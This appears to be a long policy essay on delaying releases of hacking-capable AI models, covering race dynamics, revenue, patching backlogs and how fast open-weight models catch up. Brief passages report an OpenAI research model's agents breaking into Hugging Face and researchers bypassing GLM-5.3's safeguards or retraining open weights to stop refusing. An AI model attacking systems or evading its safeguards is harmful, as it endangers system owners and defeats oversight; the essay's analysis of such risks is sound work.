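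Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety, if that formula gives more than 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

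If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so when *e* is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Knowing each other's capability also raises the chance of disaster in a two-team race from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions.

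Information helps in the assurance game when it shows a developer that its rival intends to wait, because waiting is then safer. Learning that the rival is able to catch up makes waiting riskier. A developer that publishes its test scores shows rivals whether it can catch up, but not whether it intends to wait.

The model describes a single race with one prize, where the danger comes from how the winner builds its AI. Delaying the release of a finished AI system is a different decision, because the harm comes from people who misuse the system. The percentages therefore don't apply to such a delay, but the influence of a small lead probably does. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation harder even if the race never ends and companies keep trying to stay ahead. Amodei has said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

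### What happened to customers and money in late 2026?

The size of *S*, the customers who would switch, depends on how easily they can move between models, and they seem to move quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered weak by the company's standards. He blamed a period when its models were less useful relative to its rivals'. Users had disliked several Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

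Mowshowitz also listed problems with data retention on Fable. He probably meant Anthropic's 30-day storage of all Fable traffic. If so, a safety measure may have cost the company some business even after the model's release.

OpenAI's sales grew 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore, but its annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini reported that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. One early tester wouldn't recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Meanwhile, Google's new Neon model was gaining users.

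On these figures, a developer that holds back its best model could lose customers within a quarter, but customers who leave that easily can also come back once the model is out. GPT-6.2 also shows that releasing a model doesn't guarantee more revenue. The example at the start assumed a 10% increase, but a developer loses no revenue by holding a model that wouldn't have added any.

Both companies seem to have enough cash to wait six weeks. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at its current spending rate. The pressure on OpenAI comes more from investors. Its operating loss was $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, and it plans to go public in 2027. A company in that position wants to show growth, which a hold would delay.

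Anthropic can afford to wait more easily. Its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, and it had $131 billion on hand before its November public offering, which raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay without waiting for anyone else.

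Investors in other companies also have an interest in fast releases. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12% when news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on December 4, though investors were also reacting to a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before.

### Did investors reward Anthropic for slowing down?

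Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on November 30, after it announced the training delay, Nolan reported. Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) reported a rise of as much as 12%, from $91.88 to $103. One day's price is very weak evidence that investors like caution.

The delay was only one part of a long essay that also covered staff moves and proposed legislation. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, so large swings were likely. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports that the company confirmed the next day that it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, but said this had no practical consequences for today's security.

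The size of the jump is another reason for doubt. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 7% is about $105 billion. A six-week delay is unlikely to be worth that much to shareholders, so traders were probably reacting to other news as well.

Even if the delay caused the rise, that wouldn't tell us much about holding back a finished model, because Anthropic kept selling all its existing products during the delay, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

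### The legal cost of not waiting

Moving too fast can bring legal trouble, which makes waiting more attractive. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

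In November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

But a hold on general release wouldn't have prevented that break-in. Commey notes that OpenAI traced it mainly to a research model that only the company could use, running with reduced safeguards during a test. The suit therefore gives developers a reason to limit internal use and improve containment. For a hold, it matters more whether a developer must pay when a customer uses a released model to attack somebody else. Neither California's case over the break-in nor the FTC's consumer protection inquiry is likely to settle that question.

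A victim who sued the developer over such an attack would face difficulties, because the criminal chose to attack and the developer could argue that another company's model would have worked just as well. But a developer that had publicly warned about its model would find it hard to call the damage unforeseeable. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

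Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues argue that these companies don't compete by cutting safety because regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of their failures, which in the formula means a higher *χ*. Lawsuits can raise *χ* only so far, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If an attack did $1 trillion of damage and a court took all of OpenAI's $130 billion, the company would have paid for only 13% of the harm.

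## Can critical systems be patched before the next model arrives?

A developer that is willing to hold back a model still has to decide when to release it. It could wait until the owners of critical systems have patched the flaws the model can find. This only works if they can install patches faster than new models arrive, because new models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released a stronger model about every two months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, having already found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days later and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 63 days after that. By October 6 it was offering defenders Mythos 5.1. The gaps are even shorter when rivals are included, since OpenAI began selling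 GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement.

Maintainers who fix every flaw one model finds can't assume that the next model will find none. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mythos Preview then found 271 more there.

### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic's scan of open-source software is the best public record of what happens to a large batch of AI-found flaws. When the company announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the findings. By May 22 the scan had produced 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical.

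Each finding is an unchecked claim until triage, when somebody checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do this. They reproduce the flaw, rate its severity, and write a report for the software's maintainers, who check the flaw again before they start on a patch.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones:

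| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The first backlog is at triage. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six of the total. They confirmed 94% of these as real, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers, partly because Anthropic lacked the capacity to report the rest.

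Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In early October, it had put the number of unchecked reports at nearly 5,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The total fell after the company found that many of its reports were duplicates (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*).

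The second queue is with the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Between May and November, they received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic sent them no new reports.

The actual wait should be shorter than that, because some of the reports are wrong and need no patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the curl project had published 34 of them by early November. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and was still assessing nine. But maintainers still have to read the wrong reports before rejecting them, and some have asked Anthropic to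 slow down.

Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. But they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The average probably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so it would leave out those that take longer.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, judges the project much more harshly, counting only 217 fixes by November and only 15 in the previous two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference between 217 and 629 to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed," while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since released a patch for, whether or not they replied to the report.

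The larger count seems more relevant here, though it is Anthropic's own and outsiders can't fully check it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that it stood at 421 in early September. So maintainers have kept releasing three or four patches a day. Repair hasn't stalled, as VulnCheck suggests, but it hasn't sped up much either, while findings have kept accumulating.

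These figures exclude the software that Glasswing's partners own. Cornelißen points out that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears on the dashboard. The partners may well be doing better than the volunteers.

### From a fix to a protected machine

In the table, "patched" means only that a patch exists, and Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed it. Estimates of how long installation takes vary a lot depending on who measures it.

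Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the latest figures from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, the telecoms company. They cover 13,000 organizations and a US government catalog of flaws that attackers have used. The median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before, and the share that organizations had fully patched fell to 26%, from 38%. The median presumably leaves out flaws that stayed open, because half of all the flaws can't have been fully patched within 43 days if only about a quarter ever were.

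The credit rating agency Moody's found longer delays, with a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers had used and 107 days for others, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Moody's data, from February 2026, and Verizon's both predate the surge in AI-found flaws. Organizations now have more patches to install, and Microsoft released a record number three months in a row.

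Those figures describe organizations in general. Comparable numbers for power stations, water systems, hospitals and industrial controls are scarce, but there are good reasons to expect longer delays:

- **Maintenance windows.** A power plant can't restart its control computers whenever a patch comes out. It may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which might happen once a year.
- **Certification.** The manufacturer of a medical scanner or a safety controller often has to test and approve a patch before the customer can install it.
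- **Unsupported equipment.** Some machines outlive the software inside them by decades. If nobody writes patches for that software any more, the owner can only isolate the machine or replace it.
- **Few staff.** A small water utility may not employ anyone who works on security full time.

According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, schools, hospitals and utilities cannot afford to buy the best defenses or replace old systems that no longer get patches.

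A simple model shows how much these delays matter. Suppose that on any given day every unpatched system has the same chance of getting the patch. Installation times then follow an exponential distribution, and if the average time is *m* days, the share of systems still exposed after *t* days is

*e*^(−*t*/*m*)

The table works this out for three averages. An average of 63 days gives a median of 44, close to Verizon's figure. An average of 126 days gives a median of 87, the same as Moody's. The one-year average is a guess for industrial or medical equipment that is slow to patch. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

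| Days since the patch came out | Still exposed, 63-day average | Still exposed, 126-day average | Still exposed, one-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62% | 79% | 92% |
| 63 | 37% | 61% | 84% |
| 90 | 24% | 49% | 78% |
| 168 | 7% | 26% | 63% |

The second row is the time between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of Fable 5. Even if maintainers had published a patch on the day of the announcement, more than a third of the fastest group and most of the slowest group would still have been exposed when Fable 5 came out. Any time spent on triage and repair would add to the delay.

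The model also overestimates long-run patching because it assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch, and some owners never do. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon found in 2025 that organizations had fully patched only about 54% of flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, over the year.

### How soon do attackers use a published flaw?

Attackers can move much faster than this. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an AI model turned published fixes into working exploits within hours. Attacks on real systems take a little longer. The security firm Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers began using high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). It also found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability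 exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

Even if systems take an average of 63 days to install a patch, 95% are still exposed after three days. Installing patches twice as fast would only reduce that to 91%. Faster patching is still worth doing, but mostly because it shortens the long period of exposure after the first attacks.

Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Among 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalog, Heaton found a median of 272 days between the publication of a flaw and confirmation that attackers had used it. The gap was more than a year for 47% of the flaws.

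Part of the difference arises because the catalog only began in 2021, so an older flaw's confirmation date is when the government added it, perhaps years after the first attack. But Heaton's broader point is right, because attackers keep using old flaws for as long as they find unpatched machines. That matters most for hospitals and utilities, where old flaws go unpatched longest.

Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. Even allowing for AI use that investigators can't see, this suggests attackers were already fast without the best models. Holding back a new model doesn't slow those attackers down.

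### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to cope with a leak of the PHP2Shell flaws just before the patch came out. Repairing just this pair of flaws had taken ten weeks, longer than the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had seen the bugs in 2024 and were concerned, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. Two years later, Calif's exploits turned the same bugs into an emergency.

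Pearlman recounts another leak besides the catalog numbers and Calif's video. On the morning of October 21, the software company Chainguard published ready-built copies of PHP that already contained the fix, so attackers could compare the new code with the old. Early leaks also listed the flaws' severity score as 10, the maximum, when it was actually 9.2.

The PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard warned that the only real protection was to patch or upgrade, although some people suggested changing PHP's settings in the meantime. The official fixes covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners of sites on older versions first had to upgrade, which can break a site's other software.

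The result was much better than many people had feared. At the end of October, Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In the second week, security commentator Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on honeypots (decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers) and had seen no evidence of a real breach. On November 4, the headline on Ferreira's article still described the exploit as one that "ravages servers," which is hard to reconcile with those accounts.

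Sanabria attributed much of this to luck. The flaws were very hard to exploit, the exploits that circulated publicly didn't seem to work, and the two firms with working ones kept them private. Huge publicity also got security teams the support they needed to patch at once. A maintainer can't expect that much attention for each of several thousand flaws. When PHP's maintainers found a third, less dangerous flaw, they left its fix for a routine release, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026).

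The emergency also provides little evidence about equipment that is hard to update. PHP runs inside old home routers, storage devices and company appliances as well as on websites. Sanabria advised treating these devices as low risk as long as untrusted networks couldn't reach them. That is sensible in an emergency, but it leaves the flaw in place.

### Can "until hardened" ever be satisfied?

A promise to hold a model "until critical systems are hardened" could mean holding it until no serious flaws are left, but nobody could ever show that this had happened, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. It could also mean waiting until every owner has installed every patch, in which case the hold would never end, because some machines will never get patched.

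The condition can have an end point if it specifies the flaws, the systems and the share of systems that must be patched. For example, a developer could wait until 90% of internet-facing servers had installed patches for an agreed list of flaws. In the model above, reaching 90% takes 145 days if the average patch time is 63 days, 290 days if it is 126 days, and 840 days if it is one year. All three are longer than the time between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

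A shorter list of flaws to patch would make the work easier, and there is a good case for one. Attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of known flaws, according to Just Security. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also found that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Claude's severity ratings are a poor way to choose the list, though. Garrity compared flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

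But the old rates of exploitation partly reflect how much skilled work an exploit used to take. If a model can do that work with little human effort, attackers may use flaws that once took too much work to exploit. PHP2Shell illustrates this risk. The 2024 researchers reasonably judged at the time that the bugs weren't exploitable, and that judgment would have kept them off almost any patching list.

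The developer has to decide when to close the list of flaws to patch. If it adds flaws whenever a stronger model finds them, the hold may never end. Closing the list on the first day means the hold will end, but the systems will be ready only for the model that produced the list. Closing it on the first day still seems to me the better rule for ending a hold, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee of safety.

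The condition has to allow other protection for machines that can't get a patch. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second login step, and detailed logs, none of which depend on a particular patch. An owner can also disconnect an old controller from the internet. Owners can often take these measures before the next planned shutdown, although the flaw remains.

### Would AI-written fixes help?

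AI models can both find flaws and write patches for them, which has already made patching much faster in some places. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. That is around 30 times the rate at which the open-source flaws in its scan were patched.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the severity of those 2,100 flaws isn't public. Anthropic attributes the speed to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting. Anthropic's *Claude Security* explains that the tool drafts a patch for each flaw, but a person still has to approve it. A company can assign an employee to do that, but a volunteer with a day job has less time, and a bad patch to a widely used library could break software for millions of people.

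Volunteer maintainers might benefit more from better reports than from more of them. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted project that checks every finding before contacting a maintainer and includes a reproducible demonstration in the report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and self-reported, but the rate is far above the 12% in Anthropic's scan. Companies can also do some of the repairs themselves. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

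Even if AI could repair software instantly, operators would still need time to install the patch. Suppose AI had cut PHP's ten-week repair to one day. For systems that take 63 days on average to install a patch, the total wait would fall from 133 days to 64, or by about half. For equipment that takes a year to install one, it would fall from 435 days to 366, or by only 16%. AI-written fixes therefore help ordinary software much more than power stations and hospitals, unless AI also speeds up the testing and approval that come before installation.

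Unlike patching, formal verification can finish hardening a program against a particular kind of flaw. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that the program has a certain property for every possible input. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has published are memory errors, like the one in FFmpeg. If a proof rules out memory errors in a program, and the proof's assumptions hold, a stronger model won't find any there later.

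A proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates by exploiting a flaw in how wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, checked them. An attacker could use a forged certificate to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. A proof that wolfSSL had no memory errors wouldn't have caught the flaw. Verified code also protects a device only after its owner installs it, and for old industrial equipment that may mean buying a new device.

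## How soon do other developers reach the same capability?

Hardening takes months, and delaying a model's release can give defenders that time only until attackers have an adequate substitute. OpenAI was selling a comparable model, with filters, about two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. An open-weight model with similar skill at writing exploits followed in less than five months.

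Catch-up time is how long another developer, or an open-weight model, takes to match a capability after one developer reaches it. It depends a lot on what counts as a match.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

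AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks ranged from 18 that needed little security experience to 8 for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

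AISI also ran the models on a few simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview had completed in 6 of 10 attempts and which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier.

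The open-weight models were much cheaper to run than Opus. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts partly make up for V4-Pro being weaker, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

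AISI trusts its network results less than its short-task results because it has only a few networks. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Both open-weight models had matched only closed models from February or earlier, which is the most important limit for judging a hold. AISI warned that its results don't predict when open-weight models will match the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

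### When did open-weight models match Mythos Preview?

Some people thought other developers had already reached the same capability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued this in late June, about two months too early. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but that it was weaker than models already on public sale, such as Opus 4.8.

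On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained through practice to find vulnerabilities. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So a Chinese developer also gave defenders a head start, though a very short one. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at writing exploits.

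*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in September, states that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but the gap is small enough that the general conclusion is probably right.

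If Z.ai published the weights on schedule, they came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If systems took an average of 63 days to install a patch, it would take about 143 days for 90% of them to install it, leaving no time to check reports and write fixes first.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines several cyber tests, while Anthropic's count covers only exploits. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, gives March or April, which would agree with Anthropic.

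### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates range from about two to ten months. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a gap of about 5.7 months on 291 offensive cyber tasks. On general capability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a commercially available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight models.

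| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May | The best at each date | General | 4 on average |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 3 |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 6 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to a test they can see, which is a reason to discount GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym, a public benchmark.

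The gap also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. A developer therefore can't count on a four-month lead just because the average gap is four months.

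Most of these figures combine the gap between the US and China with the gap between closed and open models, because the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo helps separate the two gaps. In December it was the best American open-weight model, and about three months behind the best Chinese one. All the figures exclude unreleased models, so they can't show how far apart the two countries' labs are when those models are counted.

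### Routes to a substitute

An attacker doesn't have to wait for any particular developer to catch up. Commey models each route to a substitute as having its own constant rate, and the attacker uses whichever comes first. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

*λ* = *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + *λ*₃ + …

and the average wait is 1/*λ*. Suppose that an attacker would wait six months on average for an open-weight release, 12 for a model distilled from the original, and 12 for resold access. The combined rate is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/3 per month, so the average wait is only three months, and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting a substitute within 63 days. Shutting off resold access completely would raise the average wait to just four months.

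These numbers are invented, and the formula is too simple. Training a model takes months, so a new substitute is unlikely in the first week and becomes more likely later. The routes also depend on each other, since a distilled model may be released with open weights.

The best evidence is for independent development. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both were far above GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, and Opus 4.7, at 48.6%. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 by copying a model that Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier and that the public couldn't use, so holding back Mythos Preview almost certainly did nothing to delay GPT-5.5.

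In **distillation**, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model, so delaying its general release makes distillation much harder.

The public evidence for distillation is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder argued that the poor cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation. The results are consistent with distillation, because a model trained on filtered answers would have seen few exploits, but they are equally consistent with Moonshot not having trained its model to hack. Fable 5 is also unlikely to have been the main source, because it had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Older Claude models had been available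 for much longer.

**Resold access** is the simplest route because nobody has to train a model. Someone with an approved account sells the use of it to a person the developer would have refused. Commey includes it among the routes open to well-funded attackers, but it is hard to measure because sellers and buyers both hide it. The buyer gets whatever filters apply to the account, so an account with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber would be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. The developer could still close the account.

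**Open-weight release** is the only one of these routes that gives everybody the model at once. Safeguards don't help much after that. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

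Theft of the weights would be faster than any kind of catching up, because the thief gets the original model.

### A high score, a download and a working attack

When people say a rival has "caught up," they may mean that its model gets the same score on a benchmark, that anyone can obtain the model, or that attackers can actually use it. These can happen months apart. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27, but we can't tell from either date when an attacker could use it to do what Mythos Preview can do.

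On benchmarks, how far other developers lag depends on the subject tested. Raschka's general index puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released, but it was much weaker at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

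But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. For a criminal with many small, badly defended targets, one success in ten may be enough. A model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network without help.

Even models with equal scores can differ in capability. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes an exploit benchmark on which models used the intended flaw in 36.4% to 83.1% of their successes, depending on the model. In the rest, they reached the goal through some other bug, which is still hacking but doesn't show that they could exploit the intended flaw.

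Customers could use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service from the first day, before the weights came out. When the two government institutes tested it, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks. Once the weights came out on July 27, Moonshot could no longer see what users were doing or cut them off.

Running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 requires a lot of hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. If we assume each rents for $3 an hour, 64 would cost about $4,600 a day. Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* advises most teams to try the hosted version first.

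That would stop a teenager with a gaming computer, but not a government or a successful ransomware gang. The recommended hardware is for running the model efficiently, so a patient attacker might manage with less. Other companies can also host the model and charge by the token. For people who have only their own computer, the delay is longer but still limited. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

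The best evidence of working use comes from tests of GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. It produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords. Unlike the exploits in Anthropic's own Firefox tests, these worked on the whole browser. However, this was a controlled experiment by skilled researchers, not a crime.

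Known crimes have been slower to appear. Blanco reports that in early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model. Lambert returned to the subject at the end of the month, after PHP2Shell and several other emergencies, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). PHP2Shell is poor evidence against open-weight models, however, because Calif found its exploit with a closed one. The lack of attributed attacks is also only weakly reassuring, because an attacker who runs a model on private machines leaves no account for a developer to investigate, and victims rarely learn which model, if any, wrote the exploit.

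## Does a delay hold back defenders more than attackers?

A hold on general release applies to everyone without special access, most of whom aren't criminals. A hospital's security team has to wait until the hold ends, but a foreign intelligence service might not have to, because it can steal a copy, buy access through a middleman or use another country's model.

The usual remedy is differential access, which means limiting who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Developers should be more selective with more dangerous models. They can encourage everyone to use a weak model, offer a stronger one in tiers to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous ones to a handful of trusted organizations. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber uses tiers, and the first months of Project Glasswing were close to the strictest approach. Choosing which defenders get access is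 hard because the organizations best able to use the model are often not the ones in most danger.

Two mathematical models from 2026 address when a delay helps. In the first, giving defenders early access is nearly always worthwhile, but in the second, restricting an AI model can give skilled attackers an advantage. The results differ largely because the first assumes attackers have no other way to get the capability.

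### A race over each flaw

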